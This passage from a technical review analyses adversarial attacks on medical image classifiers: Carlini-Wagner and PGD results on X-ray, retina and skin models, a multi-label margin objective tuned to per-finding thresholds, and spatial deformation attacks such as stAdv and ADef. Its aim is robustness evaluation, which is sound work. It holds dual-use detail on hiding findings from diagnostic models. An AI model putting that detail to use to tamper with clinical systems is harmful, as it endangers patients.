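where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The plain margin grows if a network multiplies all its logits by a constant, and extreme scaling could in principle disrupt the attack. The ratio stays the same.

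AutoAttack became the usual way to measure robustness, and Carlini and Wagner's original procedure is now mostly a baseline. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard gave AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). In 2026, Scionis and colleagues argued against fixed-epsilon leaderboards, which they still treated as the norm. For measuring the smallest change, the top L2 attacks in *AttackBench*'s 2024 ranking include newer minimum-norm methods and, less predictably, AutoAttack's PGD combined with a search over epsilon.

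Medical imaging has been slower to change, and Pal and colleagues' 2026 study of chest X-rays still used FGSM and PGD. The difficulty may be partly practical, because the ratio above needs a third logit and the targeted form that AutoAttack uses needs a fourth. Neither is defined for a classifier that only separates pneumothorax from no pneumothorax. Anyone testing such a model has to replace that part of AutoAttack, most obviously with the plain margin loss.

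## Carlini and Wagner results on diagnostic classifiers

The fullest set of Carlini and Wagner results on medical images comes from Ma and colleagues, who released their experiments in 2019 and published them in a journal in 2021. Their "CW" attack was the hybrid that runs PGD with the margin loss. Their results therefore show how much the attack degrades the classifier within a fixed epsilon, not the smallest change that would fool it. Three other groups ran versions closer to the original attack, mostly on chest X-rays.

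### Four attacks on three kinds of image

Like Finlayson and colleagues, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for each of the same three tasks. They ran four untargeted white-box attacks. PGD and the hybrid took 20 steps each, and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) took 40 smaller steps. The table gives accuracy and AUROC at an epsilon of 1/255.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
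| None | 91.03% / 0.819 | 93.99% / 0.613 | 87.62% / 0.787 |
| FGSM | 1.15% / 0.037 | 1.90% / 0.010 | 29.98% / 0.206 |
| BIM | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.21% / 0.001 |
| PGD | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.43% / 0.007 |
| CW (hybrid) | 0.04% / 0.001 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.21% / 0.001 |

The results of the three iterative attacks differ by only a few images, as one would expect on two-class tasks. Before any attack, the network correctly classified 467 of the 533 images in the skin test set. The percentages under attack fit shares of those 467, so it seems that PGD left two images correctly classified and that BIM and the hybrid attack left one each.

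The chest X-ray column is of limited use because the network performed poorly even before any attack. Its AUROC was 0.613, not far above guessing, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' network reached 0.937 on the same task. An accuracy of 94% with such a poor AUROC suggests that most of the test images were healthy and that the network classified nearly all images as healthy. If so, the attacks mostly produced false alarms, and the zeros are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could hide a real pneumothorax.

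Ma and colleagues also trained a three-class X-ray network (no finding, pneumothorax or mass) and a four-class one that added nodules. At 1/255 all three iterative attacks brought accuracy to zero on both. The attacks differ only at a smaller epsilon, 0.3/255:

| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
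| BIM | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| CW (hybrid) | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

They conclude that classifiers with more classes are more vulnerable. Unsurprisingly, FGSM, BIM and PGD follow that pattern, since an untargeted attack on four classes can succeed with any of three wrong answers, but the hybrid doesn't. On three classes, where the choice of loss could matter, the margin loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy.

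A change of 0.3 grey levels also disappears when the image is saved with 256 grey levels. The second table therefore applies to an attacker who can pass numbers straight to the network or use a file format that stores finer steps. The first table may also be affected, because the networks took pixel values from −1 to 1, and if epsilon applies on that scale, 1/255 is only half a grey level.

Later summaries can omit that this was a hybrid. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (2022) describes what appears to be the same experiment, on three datasets with ResNet-50, and lists "C&W" beside FGSM, PGD and BIM without specifying the version.

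### Why medical networks seemed so fragile

Ma and colleagues argue that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs. Their iterative attacks fooled the two-class networks more than 99% of the time with an epsilon below 1/255, while attacks on photographs often need more than 8/255. But the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks, which must reach one chosen class, often out of a thousand. In Carlini and Wagner's original paper, untargeted attacks on photographs needed an average distortion of about one grey level. The comparison is rough, because an average over images is not the same as a limit that works on nearly all of them, but the real gap is probably much smaller than eightfold.

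The first of their two explanations for the fragility is texture. They computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change most affects the network's loss, and found that the marked areas were much larger in some medical images than in photographs. They suggest that rich biological texture draws the network's attention to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. They call this only a partial answer, since photographs can have complex textures too. I think it is weaker than that. A saliency map shows the gradient, and a large area of high gradient is close to the definition of vulnerability to FGSM, so the maps describe the fragility more than they explain it. To show that texture is the cause, one would have to vary the texture and hold everything else fixed.

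The other explanation, which they consider more important, is that networks built for a thousand kinds of everyday object are too large for simple medical tasks. They moved images in two directions, one from the classifier's own gradient and one from separately trained networks, and recorded the loss for changes of up to 8/255. The loss rose very steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around photographs. This is good evidence of steepness, but it doesn't show that network size is the cause, because every network in the study was a ResNet-50. Training smaller networks on the same images would test that directly.

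Their own results fit the explanation badly in one respect. The network resisted FGSM best on the skin task, even though it was most oversized relative to its data there, with 18,438 training images compared with 75,397 for the retina task.

Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested four networks in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, which allows a rough comparison across network sizes. The networks classified chest X-rays using six labels, such as edema and pleural effusion. Their average AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88 with no attack. The results under white-box PGD follow.

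| Network | Weights (millions) | Average AUROC under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 0.027 |
| Inception v3 | 24.7 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 0.041 |
| VGG16 | 138.4 | 0.095 |

After the attack, the smallest network had the lowest AUROC and the largest had the highest, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. I wouldn't put much weight on this either, because an epsilon of 0.3 is very large for an X-ray and the four networks differ in design as well as size. The explanation is more untested than refuted, and *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (2024) still offers it as a likely reason for large drops in accuracy.

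### The L2 attack on chest X-rays

Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, ran the L2 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack as a baseline for their own attack. They used a set of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, and trained a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a compact MobileNet. All three classified between 87% and 89% of images correctly. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with the default settings of Foolbox, a public library of attacks, and did not list the number of steps.

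The attack changed the label every time on all three networks. An attack with no limit on distance should do that, so the distance it needed would have been more informative. The results table instead reports BRISQUE, an automatic image quality score on which higher is worse. The Carlini and Wagner images scored about 30, almost exactly the same as the BIM images. Distances would also have helped show whether network size matters, by comparing the change needed to fool MobileNet with the change needed to fool ResNet-50.

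In their tests, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 67.8% of images and each of the two smaller networks on about 30%. This gap may not mean that larger networks are more fragile, because FGSM probably altered the ResNet-50 images far more. Those images had a BRISQUE score of 67, against about 28.5 for the other two networks.

The Carlini and Wagner images almost never worked on a different network, with transfer rates between 0% and 1.08% depending on the pair. A kappa of 0, the usual default, could be part of the reason, because it leaves each image right on the decision boundary of the network under attack. It can't fully explain the result, because BIM has no kappa and transferred no better. The transferred PGD attack of Finlayson and colleagues was far more effective, but their substitute had the same architecture as the target.

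Tian and colleagues' own attack multiplies the X-ray by a smooth pattern of light and dark, like the uneven brightness a poor exposure can cause. With full access to the networks, it fooled them on only 34% to 39% of images. It transferred to other networks on 6% to 20% of images, many times the rate of the Carlini and Wagner attack. An attacker without access to the hospital's model would therefore do better with Tian and colleagues' attack, even though it looks weaker in a white-box test.

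### Tests with fewer steps

Tripathi and Mishra (2020), in *Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation*, attacked networks that detect COVID-19. They had 1,125 chest X-rays, of which only 125 showed COVID-19, and 797 CT images. Their Carlini and Wagner attack used 500 steps with kappa at 2 and a single value of $c$, also 2, so it didn't search for the smallest sufficient $c$. These are the accuracies of their ResNet-18 on the two-class tasks:

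| Attack | Settings | X-ray | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.28% | 89.19% |
| FGSM | epsilon 0.008 | 47.12% | 43.71% |
| PGD, no random start | epsilon 0.3, 40 steps | 54.34% | 48.19% |
| PGD, random start | epsilon 0.3, 40 steps | 50.12% | 47.52% |
| BIM | epsilon 8/255, 10 steps | 9.17% | 8.12% |
| DeepFool | 20 steps | 14.61% | 12.19% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 500 steps | 10.74% | 9.89% |

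Something is wrong with the PGD rows in the table, so the Carlini and Wagner attack's large lead over PGD doesn't show how it compares with a working PGD. PGD without a random start is the same as BIM, and here it had nearly ten times BIM's epsilon and four times its steps, yet it did much less damage. It even did less damage than a single FGSM step of two grey levels. The Carlini and Wagner attack also fell short, since without a cap on distance it should have flipped nearly every label. The most likely reason is the fixed $c$, because a value of 2 may have been too small to move some images over the boundary.

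Tripathi and Mishra then proposed a defence that sorts grey levels into a small number of bands before the network sees them. With this defence, ResNet-18 classified 96.12% of X-rays correctly under the Carlini and Wagner attack, almost the same as the 96.81% without an attack. Plain rounding into bands of 32 grey levels did about as well, at 95.81%. Sorting into bands is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. These figures may therefore reflect gradient masking, as with defensive distillation. An attacker could replace the step function with a smooth one when computing the gradient.

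An earlier study by Xue, Peng and colleagues (2019), *Improving Robustness of Medical Image Diagnosis with Denoising Convolutional Neural Networks*, did search over $c$. It ran five rounds of 1,000 steps each, or 5,000 gradient computations per image, a fortieth of the number Carlini and Wagner used when comparing penalties. The images were skin lesions in four classes and chest X-rays in three.

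To test a defence, they trained the classifier to produce the same internal features for a clean image and a copy with random noise, and also used its early layers as part of a network that removes noise. They report that this made the classifier significantly more accurate under all the attacks they tried. However, most of their tests were black-box, usually with ResNet-18 as the attacking model. Attacks that use the defended classifier's own gradients would be a much harder test.

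Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, ran PGD and an "optimizing-based" attack, which trains a second neural network to produce a perturbation for each new image in a single pass. This attack can also be mistaken for Carlini and Wagner's, because Ma and colleagues use a similar name for that method. At its larger setting, the optimizing-based attack lowered a melanoma classifier's accuracy on validation images from 87.5% to 21.9%, while PGD at 4/255 lowered it to zero in four steps.

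### Adapting the attack to several diseases at once

The margin loss compares the logit of the true class with the highest logit among the other classes. A multi-label X-ray model can predict several diseases at once, so the attacker has to push each logit past its own threshold.

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) proposed ML-CW, a multi-label version of the attack. The attacker chooses which labels to change and which to keep, and the loss has a separate penalty for each choice that the current image fails to satisfy. If two images satisfy the same number of choices, the one with less distortion is better. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) describes the same attack with a binary search for the penalty weight, as in the original Carlini and Wagner attack, and a threshold of 0 for every label.

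Diagnostic models often don't share one threshold. The developers of *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a model for 14 chest findings, tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 for each finding and kept the one with the best average of sensitivity and specificity. A threshold $t_k$ on the probability of disease $k$ corresponds to a threshold $b_k = \log\frac{t_k}{1-t_k}$ on its logit. With $s_k = 1$ for a disease that is present and $-1$ for one that is absent, the objective becomes

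$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_{k \in A} \max\big(s_k\,(z_k(x+\delta) - b_k),\; -\kappa\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of diseases whose answers the attacker wants to change. To keep another disease's answer as it is, the attacker adds a term for it with the sign of $s_k$ reversed.

Suppose a model gives an effusion a logit of 1.5, which is a probability of 0.82, and the software reports effusions above a probability threshold of 0.3. That threshold is −0.85 on the logit scale, so the attack has to lower the logit by 2.35. An attack written for a threshold of 0.5 would stop after lowering it by 1.5, and the software would still report the effusion. The thresholds are not part of the network's weights, so an attacker who has the weights may not know the thresholds. Raising kappa to 2.2 would cover any threshold down to 0.1, but it would require a larger change to the image.

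The choice of loss should also matter more here than on a two-class task. Rao and colleagues attacked their networks through binary cross-entropy, the usual training loss for such models, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

with $y_k$ equal to 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. For a disease that the model still detects with a probability of 0.99, the factor in front has a size of 0.01. For one that the attack has already pushed down to 0.1, it is 0.9. Cross-entropy therefore pushes hardest on the diseases it has already hidden and barely pushes on the one that is left. On a two-class task the single factor drops out when PGD takes the sign, but several unequal factors can change the direction of the step. The margin version gives each disease that still needs changing the same factor and ignores the rest once they are past their thresholds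 by kappa.

Pal and colleagues also used binary cross-entropy in 2026, although their attack counts as a failure if the model still detects even one disease. The margin version should help most in that setting.

### Newer networks and newer attacks

Ma, Tian, Tripathi, Xue and their co-authors all attacked convolutional networks, which analyse an image with small sliding filters. Their figures may not apply to transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another, or to medical foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. The steepness of the loss and the distance to the decision boundary could both differ in these models.

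Some recent attacks on medical images also aim for something other than the smallest pixel change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed *LatAtk* to concentrate on the lesion and to transfer well to other networks. Ma and colleagues had suggested targeting diseased regions because such attacks might be harder to tell from normal images. Pal and colleagues generate altered X-rays with a diffusion model, and their objective adds a classification loss to a measure of visual difference between the two images, computed using VGG19 with its weights fixed. Carlini and Wagner minimised the same kind of sum, but with L2 distance instead of a learned measure of visual similarity.

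## Spatial attacks and their use on medical images

A spatial attack moves pixels, whereas every attack described so far changes their brightness or colour. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large change in both L2 and L-infinity distance, even though the shift is too small to matter to a radiologist. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced stAdv, an attack that exploits this mismatch. It keeps Carlini and Wagner's margin loss but replaces the penalty on pixel changes with a penalty on uneven movement. Nearly all the evidence on spatial attacks comes from handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and very little comes from diagnostic classifiers.

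### Moving pixels with a flow field

The attacker describes the movement with a flow field, which gives a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each pixel of the new image. To fill in a pixel, the attack starts at the same position in the original image, moves by that pixel's displacement, and copies the value there. The displacements therefore point from the new image back to the original, so a field that points right everywhere shifts the picture to the left.

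A displacement is rarely a whole number of pixels, so the sampling point usually falls between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation averages those four and gives more weight to the nearer ones. If pixel $i$ is at $(u_i, v_i)$ and its displacement is $(\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$, its new value is

$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N} x_q\,\big(1 - |u_i + \Delta u_i - u_q|\big)\big(1 - |v_i + \Delta v_i - v_q|\big)$$

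where $N$ is the set of four pixels around the sampling point.

For example, a two-by-two-pixel patch might have grey levels 100 and 140 in the top row and 120 and 200 in the bottom row. The top-left pixel gets a displacement of 0.25 pixels to the right and 0.5 pixels down.

| Pixel | Grey level | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 100 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 37.5 |
| Top right | 140 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 17.5 |
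| Bottom left | 120 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 45 |
| Bottom right | 200 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 25 |

The new value is 125, so the pixel has changed by 25 grey levels after a shift of 0.56 pixels. Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attack allowed a change of about 5 levels, a limit that would rule out this movement even though nobody could see it. If all four pixels had started at 100, the same displacement would have changed nothing. Whether a limit on pixel values allows a given movement therefore depends on the contrast nearby.

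Each new value is a weighted average of existing ones, so it stays between 0 and 1, and the attacker needs neither clipping nor Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable. The new value also changes smoothly as the sampling point moves. In the example, the grey level rises at a rate of 60 per pixel as the point moves right and 30 per pixel as it moves down. The attacker multiplies these slopes by the ordinary pixel gradient to find how each displacement affects the classifier's output.

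The same slopes show how a spatial attack relates to FGSM. With a limit of epsilon on every pixel, FGSM can raise the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial L / \partial x_i|$. If the limit is instead a displacement of $r$ pixels, the most that a small movement can achieve in a greyscale image is about

$$r \sum_i s_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $s_i$ is the steepness of the image at pixel $i$, the change in value per pixel of distance. A displacement limit therefore behaves like a pixel limit that varies across the image. It is generous on edges and zero in flat areas such as the black surround of a retinal photograph.

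### How stAdv chooses the displacements

The attacker picks a target label and looks for the flow field $\phi$ that solves

$$\min_{\phi}\; g(x_\phi) + \lambda \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here $x_\phi$ is the image after the movement, $g$ is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, and $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$. The second term adds up how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ. It keeps the movement smooth, so the image bends instead of breaking up into noise. Xiao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 and $\kappa$ to 0.

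They minimise the sum with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the objective curves. The older L-BFGS attack is named after this optimiser. At each step, the optimiser computes a direction, starts with a long move along it, and shortens the move until the objective falls far enough.

The penalty in stAdv depends on how differently neighbouring pixels move, not on how far they move. Moving one pixel by 0.56 pixels while its neighbours stay still adds a penalty of about 0.22 on the scale of the logits. Shifting the whole image adds none, even if the shift is ten pixels. Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel image by one degree makes every pair of neighbours move slightly differently, and these differences add up to a penalty of about 175, far more than the usual gap between two logits. With these settings, stAdv will find shifts and local ripples but practically never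 a rotation, even one too small to notice, so a classifier that withstands it could still fail on a slightly tilted image.

### Success rates of stAdv

Xiao and colleagues' attack made each of three ordinary networks for handwritten digits assign the chosen target label to at least 99.95% of images. On small colour photographs, it succeeded on 99.56% of images with one network and 98.84% with another. The displacements were concentrated at edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement fell on the bike, although the picture contained other objects. Online viewers could barely tell the altered images from the originals.

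They then attacked networks that had gone through adversarial training. These are the success rates on the networks trained with PGD:

| Network | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| Digits, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| Digits, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| Photographs, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| Photographs, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

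Two other kinds of adversarial training gave similar results, with stAdv succeeding on 29% to 50% of images. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these defences do poorly against spatial attacks.

The comparison favours stAdv because FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack had to stay within the L-infinity limit that the networks had trained against, 0.3 for digits and 8 grey levels for photographs, while stAdv had no pixel limit. It is therefore odd that stAdv's success rate stayed below 50%. The fixed $\lambda$ of 0.05 may have been too large for some images. The paper also calls the setting white-box but does not make clear which network supplied the gradients, so the altered images may have been computed on the undefended networks and only tested on the defended ones. If so, an attack computed on the defended networks would do better.

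PGD training also cut stAdv's success rate from nearly 100% to between 28% and 50%, although it was not designed to defend against that attack.

A simple blur was a weaker defence against stAdv than against the pixel attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the right label on around 70% of FGSM images and 80% of Carlini and Wagner images, but on between 45% and 80% of stAdv images, depending on the network. This makes sense because averaging over nine pixels cancels faint noise but doesn't move a displaced edge back. When they added the blur to the network and ran stAdv on the combination, the attack succeeded almost every time.

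### ADef

A second deformation attack appeared in the same year. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, adapted DeepFool so that it moves pixels. Their attack has no penalty to balance against the margin. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, works out how fast the margin would fall if each pixel moved, and solves for the smallest set of displacements that brings the margin to zero. If $m$ is the true class's lead and $d_i$ is the rate at which the lead falls as pixel $i$ moves, the step is

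$$\phi_i = \frac{m}{\sum_j |d_j|^2}\, d_i$$

The attack then smooths this field with a Gaussian filter, rescales it so that it still reaches the boundary, deforms the image, and repeats the process until the label changes.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how much ADef's result can differ from a pixel attack's. Its true class led by 1, and raising the four pixels lowered that lead at rates of 10, 1, 1 and 1. Suppose the first pixel is in a nearly flat area, where its value changes by 0.05 per pixel of movement, and the other three lie on edges, where the values change by 0.5. Moving any of the four then lowers the lead at the same rate of 0.5, so ADef moves each by half a pixel. The first pixel's value changes by only 0.025 and the others' by 0.25, whereas the smallest L2 change was almost entirely in the first pixel. ADef's change is more than four times as large in L2, even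 though it shifts each pixel by only half a pixel.

On everyday photographs, ADef changed the label for 98.94% of the images that an Inception v3 network had classified correctly, and for 99.78% with a ResNet-101. Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel had moved more than 3 pixels. The largest displacement in each image averaged about 0.6 pixels. The largest change in pixel value averaged around 50 of 255 grey levels, while most attacks on such networks limit this change to about 2.

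Attacks on handwritten digits needed larger movements, of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on images 28 pixels wide. That is about 4% of the width, compared with 0.2% for Inception v3. Diagnostic classifiers usually take images at least 224 pixels wide, so based on image size, the results for photographs are probably the better guide.

Smoothing the deformation field makes the attack harder. ADef succeeded on about 99% of photographs with a narrow filter, but on only 67.5% with a filter eight times as wide. Smoother fields look more like natural bending of tissue, so an attack that had to look anatomically plausible might have a lower success rate than the headline figures.

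ADef's results on adversarially trained digit networks are less alarming than stAdv's. After PGD training, ADef succeeded on 6.67% of images with one network and 20.35% with another. The second network has the same layers as Xiao and colleagues' model C, on which stAdv had a roughly similar success rate of 28.13%. Training on images produced by ADef worked less well, since ADef still succeeded on about half of the images and PGD on all of them. Alaifari and colleagues call this result remarkable and want to see it repeated on larger images before drawing conclusions.

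Later attacks varied the same idea. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) bounds the attack by maximising the loss over a restricted set of flow fields, and trains networks against spatial and pixel attacks together. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) lists stAdv and ADef alongside an attack that combines spatial and pixel distortions.

### Searching over rotations and shifts

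A flow field for a medical image has tens of thousands of entries. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues, whom Alaifari and colleagues cite, proposed a far simpler attack that only rotates and shifts the image. Three numbers describe each change: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. The attacker can try every combination on a grid, such as the 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and keep any version that the classifier gets wrong.

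This search needs no gradient, so anyone who can submit images and read the label can run it, while stAdv and ADef both require the model's weights. The resulting rotation is also easy to attribute to positioning, because patients do not stand or lie at exactly the same angle each time.

Neither of the measures used for flow fields suits these changes. Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel image by one degree moves its corners by 2.8 pixels, nearly the limit that Alaifari and colleagues set for ADef, and rotating it by ten degrees moves them by almost 28. A radiologist would find neither rotation unusual. Anyone comparing a rotation attack with ADef has to report the angle as well as the displacement, because the largest displacement alone makes the rotation look like the more drastic change.

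### Spatial attacks on medical classifiers

Tests of diagnostic classifiers seldom include a spatial attack. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* ran six attacks on classifiers of tumour tissue, a wider selection than most, but none is spatial. The diffusion model in Pal and colleagues' 2026 study redraws the X-ray, so it could in principle move a structure as well as change its brightness, but this does not test movement by itself.

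One study of chest X-rays, Gougeh's *How Adversarial attacks affect Deep Neural Networks Detecting COVID-19?* (2021), did include a spatial attack. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* lists the study's methods as "FGSM, PGD, C&W, ST" and expands ST as "Spatial Transformations Attack". That name could refer to a flow field or a search over rotations and shifts, which are very different tests. The study ran the four attacks on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a wide ResNet, VGG-19 and Inception v3. ResNet-50 and the wide ResNet were somewhat less vulnerable than the other three.

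The summary gives no separate result for the spatial attack. It reports average drops in accuracy of 41.1% under FGSM and 25.5% under PGD, and a range of 25.5% to 56.3% across the study. The 56.3% figure must therefore belong to either the Carlini and Wagner attack or the spatial attack. If these figures really are drops, that attack reduced accuracy the most of the four.

Gougeh's figures may not be drops in accuracy. If they are, PGD did much less damage than FGSM, whereas with sensible settings it should do more. The same summary also confuses drops with remaining accuracy for another study, whose accuracy fell *to* 7.41% according to the summary's table and *by* up to 7.41% according to its text. If Gougeh's figures are the accuracy that remained, PGD is the strongest attack, as expected, and the attack with the 56.3% figure is the weakest. The spatial attack is stronger than PGD on one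 reading and weaker on the other, so these figures can't establish which is stronger on X-rays.

### Deforming CT scans

In the most detailed medical experiment with deformations, Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that outlines organs rather than one that makes a diagnosis. Their paper, *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, used abdominal CT scans from 150 people, in which experts had marked the pancreas, kidneys, liver and spleen. The team trained a U-Net, a common design for this task, to mark the same organs on single slices.

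To attack it, they trained a second network that takes in a slice and outputs a flow field and a smooth pattern of light and dark to add afterwards. Its training loss has three terms. One penalizes large changes of either kind. Another favors altered slices that a third network, trained to tell altered slices from real ones, mistakes for real. The last increases the difference between the U-Net's new outlines and its original ones until it reaches a preset amount. Once trained, the attacking network can produce several different alterations of a slice without a new search for each.

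Chen and colleagues measured the outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 100% means a perfect match. They counted an attack as successful on an organ if its score fell by 30% of its original value. These are the scores at their middle setting, where both changes together first succeeded on every organ:

| Slices | Pancreas | Kidneys | Liver | Spleen |
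|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.07 | 94.74 | 94.71 | 94.76 |
| Score needed for success | 56.05 | 66.32 | 66.30 | 66.33 |
| Deformation only | 70.46 | 82.04 | 75.06 | 70.47 |
| Light and dark only | 68.15 | 88.25 | 50.05 | 46.94 |
| Both | 53.59 | 60.07 | 11.19 | 17.21 |

Deformation alone failed on all four organs. The pattern of light and dark succeeded on the liver and spleen, and deformation did more damage only on the kidneys. Chen and colleagues suggest that organs naturally vary in position from slice to slice, so the U-Net had already learned to handle small movements, but the added shadows were new to it.

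Combining the two attacks did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. On the liver, deformation alone lowered the score by 20 points and the pattern alone by 45, but together they lowered it by 84. A spatial attack that looks mild alone may therefore matter more when the attacker can also change brightness.

The figures for deformation could overstate the harm. Moving the liver also moves its correct outline, so the experts' markings have to be adjusted to match, and Chen and colleagues do not mention doing this. If an organ were a disc with a radius of 20 pixels and the attack shifted it by 2 pixels, a perfect outline of the shifted organ would score only 94% against the old marking. The attacking network's objective has a similar flaw, since it rewards any difference from the U-Net's first outlines, even one that correctly follows the organ to its new place.

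### Ordinary rotation, shear and translation

A spatial attack searches for the movement that does the most harm. To measure how much the search adds, we also need to know how much harm ordinary movement does. A benchmark by Xu and colleagues provides part of this information. They applied 14 kinds of disturbance to their three test sets, including rotation, scaling, shear, tilt and translation, as well as noise, blur and artificial snow. Each disturbance produces a sequence of images that starts from the clean image and changes slightly from one frame to the next.

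They measured the flip probability, the share of pairs of neighbouring frames in which the predicted label changes. It was 9.52% for a melanoma classifier, 12.36% for a diabetic retinopathy classifier and 38.09% for CheXNet, which detects 14 findings on chest X-rays. At 9.52%, the label changes about twice in a sequence of 20 steps.

Xu and colleagues report one number per classifier, averaged over the disturbances, so readers can't separate the effect of rotation or shear from that of noise. The text links CheXNet's 38.09% to the scaling sequences, but the results table gives the same number for the whole benchmark.

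CheXNet's rate is much higher than the other two, possibly because its answers on 14 findings can each change. If a change in any of them counts as a flip, and the findings flip independently, a rate of 3.4% for each finding gives 38% overall. The flip rate also doesn't measure how often a classifier is wrong. A classifier that switches to the wrong answer at the first step and stays there flips once in 20 steps, and one that gives every image the same answer never flips.

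On the melanoma images, VGG19 changed its prediction only 3% as often as the main classifier, ResNet-50 12% as often and ResNet-152 49% as often. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger networks are less stable. That holds among the ResNets, but VGG19 was the most stable of all, and it is a deeper version of VGG16, which had by far the most weights in Rao and colleagues' comparison. If most lesions in the test set are benign, a network that rarely predicts melanoma would also look stable.

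Adversarial training with PGD at varying strengths reduced the flip rates to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. The training may have made the classifiers robust to these changes. But a rate of 0.0% across noise, snow and rotation is surprising for a retina model that classified only 31.1% of images correctly under PGD after the same training. Without its accuracy on the perturbed frames, we can't rule out that it had stopped distinguishing between images.

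### Training on rotated images

Many developers already rotate, crop and flip images at random during training to get more varied examples from a small dataset. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the retina classifier had this kind of training, while the chest X-ray classifier had only horizontal flips. The retina classifier changed its answer less often than the chest X-ray classifier, but the two differ in their images, design and number of labels, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training with rotation. The melanoma classifier changed its answer least often of the three, although Xu and colleagues describe only cropping and resizing for its images.

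Training on randomly rotated images can be expected to give only limited protection, because it teaches a network to do well at most angles, while an attacker needs only one that causes an error. Suppose a classifier errs at 5% of angles, so its accuracy on randomly rotated images is 95%. If the results at different angles were independent, an attacker who tried 31 angles would find an error 80% of the time. Neighbouring angles give similar images, so the results are not independent, but the attacker still succeeds much more often than with a single random angle.

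Training on rotations also doesn't cover local deformations, such as a ripple at the edge of a lesion, because rotating and shifting the whole image can't produce them. Even training on deformations left ADef succeeding on about half of the digits, so training on ordinary rotations is unlikely to do better against it.

### When a deformation changes the diagnosis

It is usually safe to assume that faint noise leaves the true label unchanged, but often unsafe to assume this of a deformation, because many diagnoses depend on shape or size. Even with digits, Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some altered images had taken on features of the new class, such as a 4 whose top had curved until it resembled a 9.

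Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is the clearest medical case. Radiologists commonly call the heart enlarged when it takes up more than half the width of the chest on a standard frontal X-ray. Suppose the chest is 180 pixels wide and the heart is 88 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, a ratio of 0.49. If an attack moves each side of the heart outwards by 2 pixels, its width becomes 92 pixels and the ratio 0.51. No pixel has moved further than Alaifari and colleagues' limit allows. If the classifier now outputs cardiomegaly, that output is correct for the new image.

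If the heart measures 110 pixels instead, the ratio is 0.61, and each side would have to move inwards by more than 10 pixels before a normal reading would be correct. So a classifier that changes its answer after a 2-pixel movement has made a real mistake. Shifting, turning or magnifying the whole image does not change the ratio, so these attacks are safer to interpret for this disease. They could still be a problem where the absolute size of a finding matters, as with a lung nodule.

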